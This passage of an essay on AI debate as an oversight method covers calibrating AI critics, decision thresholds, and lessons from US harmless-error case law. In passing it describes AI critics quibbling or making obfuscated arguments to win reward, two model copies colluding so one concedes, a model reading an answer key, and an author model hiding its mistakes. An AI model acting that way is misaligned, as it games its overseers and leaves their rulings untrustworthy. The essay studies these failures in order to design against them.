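A neat objection can still fail, and Claude Opus 4 misjudged one that did. One text claims to derive a moral duty from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave this critique an overall score of 0 or 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The raters scored it low because the first premise is only a fact about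 what Aunt Dahlia believes. The "ought" comes in with the second premise, which makes all her moral beliefs true.

These results are encouraging about experts explaining their judgements to each other, but they don't show that a novice could follow the explanations. The raters were also a small group, mostly the dataset's creators, and other people might agree less. The scoring rules give no credit for appeals to authority, so a critique that relied only on an expert's unexplained judgement would get 0 for strength, however reliable the expert was.

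### Testing judgement that a critic can't explain

A judge can find out whether an expert is reliable without understanding how the expert reaches a judgement. Goldman gives the example of eclipse predictions, which most people can't check in advance but anyone can check on the day by looking up.

The organisers of a debate could test an AI critic in the same way. Before assigning sides, they would privately ask the critic how likely the flaw is to be decisive. They would also ask it about older flaws whose importance later became clear, and compare its answers with what happened. If about 80% of the flaws it rated 80% likely to be decisive were decisive, the judge could start from the critic's estimate for the new flaw and adjust it in response to the arguments. This would give the judge some of the information that is lost when sides are assigned. The organisers should reward these private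 forecasts only for accuracy, so that the critic gains nothing by skewing them to support a later argument.

A short test can show that the critic is probably not guessing. If it labelled 20 old flaws as decisive or not by tossing a coin for each, and half were decisive, it would have about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. NASA could have tested Boisjoly similarly by asking him to sort unlabelled photographs of joints into colder and warmer flights, provided there were enough photographs and he had not seen them before. A good score would have shown that he could see an effect of temperature, though not that the next launch would fail.

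Comparing two models takes many more cases. Suppose one is right about 80% of flaws and the other about 70%. After ten independent cases, the worse model has a 40% chance of matching or beating the better one's record. After 100, the chance is about 6%.

Using track records too early can do lasting damage. In *Track Records*, Alice Huang simulated scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each tossed the coin, saw how well everyone had predicted earlier tosses, and moved towards the opinions of those with the best records. On average, they became less accurate than scientists who relied only on their own tosses. A few had good early records through luck, and the others moved towards their opinions. After that, everyone's predictions were so similar that the records could hardly show who was best.

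Huang's simulated scientists were much more accurate when they waited until the 51st toss to listen to each other. Huang didn't model AI critics, but they could also be less accurate if developers kept training them to imitate whichever one was ahead. It would be safer to keep the critics' forecasts separate until they have a long record.

A critic's long record is useful only if someone knows which of its judgements were right. Levy points out that if a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the new ones work well, you still don't know whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if engineers repair every flaw that a critic calls decisive, they never find out which of those flaws would have caused harm. The known outcomes will then come mainly from flaws that people considered safe enough to leave alone. Experts could say which repaired flaws would have caused harm, but the judge would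 then have to trust the experts. With software, the organisers can sometimes find out by running the unrepaired version on a separate test system.

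## What should the judge rule when neither critic has shown its case?

Someone has to accept or reject the work even when both critics have argued badly, so a judge with only two possible rulings needs a default for doubtful cases, and that default often determines the outcome. A judge who thinks a flaw is probably harmless may still have good reason to reject the work if being wrong would be disastrous, as with the space shuttle.

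### How sure does the judge have to be?

Suppose that accepting work with a decisive flaw costs A, and rejecting work with a harmless flaw costs R. If p is the probability that the flaw is decisive, accepting the work costs pA on average and rejecting it costs (1 − p)R. Rejecting is cheaper when pA is greater than (1 − p)R, which rearranges to:

p > R/(A + R)

With A = 9 and R = 1, the judge should reject the work if the chance that the flaw is decisive exceeds 10%. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so $9 million and $1 million give the same threshold.

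The table uses the earlier example in which 30% of similar flaws have proved decisive. The last column gives the likelihood ratio the debate must exceed to change the ruling.

| A and R | Threshold for rejecting | Ruling if the debate reveals nothing | Evidence needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 10% | Reject | 3.9 to 1 in favour of "harmless" |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | Accept | 2.3 to 1 in favour of "decisive" |
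| 1 and 9 | 90% | Accept | 21 to 1 in favour of "decisive" |

The uninformative debate described earlier left the judge's probability at 29% or 31%, so it could not have changed the ruling in any row. The prior and the harm from each kind of wrong ruling had already determined the outcome.

A and R are estimates too, but they often don't need to be precise. If A is between 4 and 19 times R, the threshold is between 5% and 20%, and a judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that the flaw is decisive should reject the work either way. Whoever runs the debate should set A and R beforehand, along with the claim and the limit on repairs. Otherwise the prosecuting critic could win by exaggerating A instead of showing that the flaw is decisive.

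### How American courts treat an admitted error

Appeal courts in the United States face a similar problem. After finding an error in a trial, a court must decide whether the error matters enough to overturn the conviction. If not, the error is "harmless". Confusingly, the role names are swapped here, because the prosecution wants to keep the conviction and so argues that the error was harmless, as the defending critic would. The convicted person argues the prosecuting critic's side.

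In *Chapman v. California* (1967), the US Supreme Court reversed the convictions of two people for murdering a bartender. Neither had testified, and the prosecutor had repeatedly told the jury to hold their silence against them. California's highest court had agreed that this violated their rights but upheld the convictions. The US Supreme Court refused to make every constitutional error grounds for reversal, but it required the state to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error had not contributed to the verdict. It based this requirement partly on an old common-law rule that whoever benefited from an error must show that it did no harm.

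The Court did not put a number on reasonable doubt. Barry Edwards (2024), in *A Scientific Framework for Analyzing the Harmfulness of Trial Errors*, mentions 90% as the level of certainty thought to remove it. By that standard, a court would overturn a conviction if there were more than a 10% chance that the error contributed to it, which is the same threshold as with A = 9 and R = 1.

The burden moves to the convicted person when the mistake was their own lawyer's. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a man sentenced to death in Florida said his lawyer had not investigated enough. The Supreme Court held that a defendant must show a "reasonable probability" that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors. That probability can be less than 50%, but showing "some conceivable effect" is not enough, because almost anything a lawyer does would meet that test. The Court put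 the burden on the defendant because, it reasoned, the government cannot prevent such errors and they are as likely to be harmless as harmful.

Other errors bring reversal without proof of their effect. *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017) gives three reasons for treating an error as "structural" in this way. The right may protect something other than an accurate verdict, such as a defendant's freedom to conduct their own defence. The error may be a kind that always makes a trial unfair, as when a defendant who cannot afford a lawyer is not given one. Or its effect may be too hard to measure, as when a court denies a defendant the lawyer of their choice. The state could then almost never prove the error harmless, so letting it try would waste time.

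Kentel Weaver's case shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Court officers kept the public, including Weaver's mother, out of the courtroom during two days of jury selection. If his lawyer had objected and then raised the issue on direct appeal, Weaver would generally have received a new trial automatically. But his lawyer didn't object, and Weaver first complained five years after the conviction. The Court said he had to show either a reasonable probability of a different result or a fundamentally unfair trial, and he could show neither. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS delves into structural error* (2017) asks how anyone could prove harm from an error defined as one whose effect nobody can determine. Part of the Court's answer was that a timely objection lets the trial judge open the courtroom, while a new trial years later is more costly and uncertain.

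The Supreme Court also addressed ties in *O'Neal v. McAninch* (1995), holding that a federal judge who is evenly balanced about whether an error affected the jury must treat it as harmful. Retrials often end in another conviction, so the Court expected this rule to free few people wrongly, while the opposite rule would keep many in prison unlawfully. The dissent called such ties "astonishingly rare" and asked why a court that was weighing the harms of each rule should require "grave doubt" instead of acting on any doubt. The formula partly supports that objection, because the threshold should be well below 50% if unlawful imprisonment is much worse than an unnecessary retrial. Later law made relief harder to get for many state prisoners. Under *Brown v. Davenport* (2022), a federal court's own grave doubt is not enough, because a statute also requires that every fair-minded jurist would find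 the error harmful.

### Judges who already believe the conclusion

Critics of these rules say that courts often ask whether the defendant is guilty instead of whether the error mattered. Harry Edwards, then chief judge of a federal appeals court, made this criticism in *To Err Is Human, but Not Always Harmless* (1995). He wrote that he and his colleagues seemed to call errors harmless "almost automatically" when the proof of guilt looked strong. He wanted courts to ask whether the error had influenced the jury, but he doubted that a judge could do this without considering the strength of the evidence.

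*Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) examined the appeals of people whom DNA tests later cleared. Of the 133 whose cases produced written decisions, 43 (32%) had a court call an error harmless. For 21 of them, a court agreed that a claim was valid but denied relief because it considered the error harmless, and 13 had a court call the evidence of guilt "overwhelming". In a matched group of 121 other convicts, 26% had a harmless-error ruling, so the innocent people were no less likely to receive one.

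These figures show that a court's confidence in someone's guilt is a poor reason to excuse an error. The 43 rulings may still have been right about the errors themselves, because a trial can contain a trivial error and convict an innocent person on the word of a mistaken eyewitness. The people whom DNA cleared also raised more claims, which gave courts more opportunities to call something harmless.

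Other evidence suggests that judges are unreliable at estimating an error's effect. Barry Edwards describes a case in which the Supreme Court was the sixth court to rule on whether one error was harmful, and each court had disagreed with the one before. The Supreme Court was also choosing between two legal standards, which may explain some of the disagreement. Edwards also cites a classic study of 3,567 criminal trials. In 19% of them, the judge would have convicted but the jury acquitted, while the reverse happened in 3%. The judges were giving their own verdicts rather than predicting the jury's, but judges who assume that a jury would think as they do would overestimate the chance of conviction.

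Wetmore (2026), in *Harmless Errors Are Harming Our Courts' Integrity*, argues that courts reviewing for harmless error have come to focus more on the defendant's guilt and less on the error's effect. One of his examples is Christopher Tapp, who was convicted of a murder in Idaho. An appeal court agreed that the police had obtained several of Tapp's statements unlawfully, but it called the error harmless, partly because Tapp had made further admissions in later interviews. The court treated those admissions as separate support, although they came from the same series of interrogations. Tapp was innocent, and another man eventually confessed. Wetmore proposes, among other things, sending such cases back for a hearing on the disputed point.

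An AI judge could make the same mistake with a proof, excusing any gap in the argument because it already believes the theorem. A better test is to remove the false step and everything that depends on it, then check whether the rest supports the claim. The judge should also check whether the remaining support came from the same source as the error, as Tapp's later admissions did.

This test is more lenient than the one Harry Edwards wanted for trials. A defendant has a right to a jury's decision, so a court may have to reverse a conviction that other evidence would support. Proofs involve no such right, so it is enough that a sound argument remains after the deletion. The judge of a proof can also inspect that argument directly, whereas appeal courts generally cannot ask jurors what influenced them.

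### Which critic should have the burden?

The defending critic should usually have the burden of proof when wrongly accepting the work would do serious harm, since it can meet that burden by showing one working repair. Barry Edwards suggests a related principle for trials, that the burden should fall on whoever was better placed to prevent the error. The defending critic represents the work of an author who could have avoided the error, though the critic didn't make it.

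If the defending critic had to answer every objection from the start, the prosecuting critic could win by listing vague worries, so the burden of proof could shift during the debate. The prosecuting critic would first have to show where the claim depends on the flaw, for example by naming a later theorem that uses the broken lemma. The defending critic would then have to repair the lemma or show that the theorem holds without it. If the prosecuting critic could not show any such dependence, the judge would rule the flaw harmless.

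The default also affects what critics learn during training, because the side that wins when the judge is confused has a reason to cause confusion:

| Rule | What the defending critic gains from | What the prosecuting critic gains from |
|---|---|---|
| Defending critic must show harmlessness | Repairs the judge can check | Keeping some doubt alive |
| Prosecuting critic must show that the flaw is decisive | Making the consequences look uncertain | Counterexamples and clear dependencies |
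| Certain flaws always bring rejection | Arguing that the flaw is not on the list | Arguing that the flaw is on the list |

A low threshold makes quibbling more profitable. A quibble that raises the judge's probability from 2% to 12% wins the case at a threshold of 10% but not at 50%. The critics in the DeepMind experiment learned to quibble for a much smaller reward than winning a case. To reject risky work without rewarding a critic for raising a slight doubt, the organisers could have the judge give a probability, apply the low threshold themselves, and reward the prosecuting critic only if the probability exceeds 50%.

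Automatic rejection makes sense for a few kinds of flaw. Under *Strickland*, courts presume harm when a defendant has no lawyer at all, because harm is very likely and the violation is easy to identify and prevent. In AI testing, a similar rule could apply when a model had access to the answer key. Its developers may never learn how much the key helped, but they can easily check whether the model could read it and block access next time. An unguarded division should not lead to automatic rejection, because the judge can usually work out whether it affects the claim.

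Courts are also stricter about late objections, but an organiser shouldn't copy that rule without considering the consequences. Withdrawing a widely used program does more harm than delaying its release, which raises R and therefore the threshold. But if the flaw endangers users, A may have risen even more. A simple deadline within the debate is easier to justify, because it prevents a critic from saving an objection until its opponent can no longer reply.

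### When to allow "unresolved"

A third ruling, "unresolved", is useful if it leads to another check. Suppose this check always finds the right answer, and let C be the loss from running it, including any delay. The judge should rule "unresolved" when C is less than both pA, the expected loss from accepting the work, and (1 − p)R, the expected loss from rejecting it.

With A = 9, R = 1 and C = 0.5, the judge should accept the work if p is below about 6%, reject it if p is above 50%, and otherwise rule "unresolved". At p = 30%, the expected loss is 2.7 from accepting, 0.7 from rejecting and 0.5 from checking. The check is never worthwhile if C is more than AR/(A + R), which is 0.9 here, because even at the 10% threshold, rejecting the work would have a lower expected loss. A check that sometimes gives the wrong answer is worth less.

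A judge who rules the dispute "unresolved" must also decide whether people can keep using the work in the meantime. That decision in effect accepts or rejects the work for now, and a temporary rejection may be as bad as a final one for an author with a deadline.

The third ruling creates another incentive problem. If each critic gets half the reward for an unresolved case, a critic that expects to lose can gain by making an obfuscated argument. Giving both critics nothing would remove that gain, but two copies of a model might then agree that one of them should concede, which would produce a clear ruling for no good reason. A better option would be to withhold the reward until the further check is finished and then give it to whichever critic was right. This would slow training, so the organisers might do it only for a random sample of unresolved cases.

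The dissent in *O'Neal* may have been right that experienced judges reading a trial record are rarely stuck. A weak judge judging an unfamiliar proof will probably be stuck more often. The organisers should therefore track how often the judge rules "unresolved" and whether those cases are harder than the rest.

### Avoiding the argument

**The judge can have the flaw repaired and the work checked again.** This often takes less effort than a debate, especially for a program with automatic tests or a proof that a computer can check. There is little reason to spend an hour arguing about whether a program needs a ten-minute patch. In the formula, "reject" now means "send it back", so R is only the loss from an unnecessary repair. If that loss is 0.1 and A is still 9, the threshold falls to 1.1%, and the judge should send back nearly all work with a confirmed flaw.

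A debate is more useful when repair is expensive or comes too late. Replacing the flawed Pentium chips was expensive enough to make it worth working out whether most users needed new ones. When people have already acted on a flawed result, they still have to work out whether to reverse their decisions after it is corrected.

**The judge can ask an expert.** This takes less work than a debate when disputes are rare and an expert can settle each one quickly, but it takes a lot of expert time when AI critics find many flaws. If they confirm 1,000 flaws a week and an expert needs half an hour for each, the work takes 500 hours. If debates resolve all but 100, the expert needs 50 hours for those, plus 22.5 hours to check a random 45 of the other 900. The sample is needed to estimate how many of the 900 rulings were wrong. If it showed that the judge was often wrong, the debates would not really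 have saved that time.

**Limiting how people use the work** makes a wrong acceptance less harmful. If a limit reduces A from 9 to 1 while R stays at 1, the threshold rises from 10% to 50%, and work with a 30% chance of a decisive flaw becomes acceptable. For example, a company could use a flawed forecasting program to plan staff lunches but not to order medicines. A limit has almost no downside when the safe uses are easy to separate from the risky ones. It fails when nobody enforces it, or when other people repeat a result without its warnings.

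### When a repair hides a deeper fault

A repair can remove the symptom that would have led someone to the real problem. Suppose a program that averages customer ratings crashes when a product has none, because it divides by zero. The author makes it return 0 in that case, which stops the crash. But products with no ratings now appear at the bottom of the rankings, as if customers had rated them 0, and this error is harder to notice than the crash was.

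Correcting only the spreadsheet formula behind *Growth in a Time of Debt* could have misled readers in a similar way. They might have trusted the new average because someone had just checked it, even though it still left out some years and used the disputed weighting.

The second check should cover the whole work, and at least one checker should not know which part the author changed. Someone should also look for other places where the author used the same method or assumption. If an AI author's proof divides by a quantity without ruling out that it is zero, looking for other such divisions may be more useful than debating the first.

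If the author keeps revising until the critic stops objecting, the final version may contain only errors that this critic cannot detect. A different critic, preferably one based on a different model, should then examine it. The organisers should also record every flaw, including those the judge called harmless. Harry Edwards warned that when courts excuse errors, the people who caused them have less reason to be careful. An AI author trained only on whether its work was accepted would likewise have no reason to avoid harmless flaws. A small penalty for each confirmed flaw could correct this without rejecting useful work, though a large one might teach the author to hide its mistakes.
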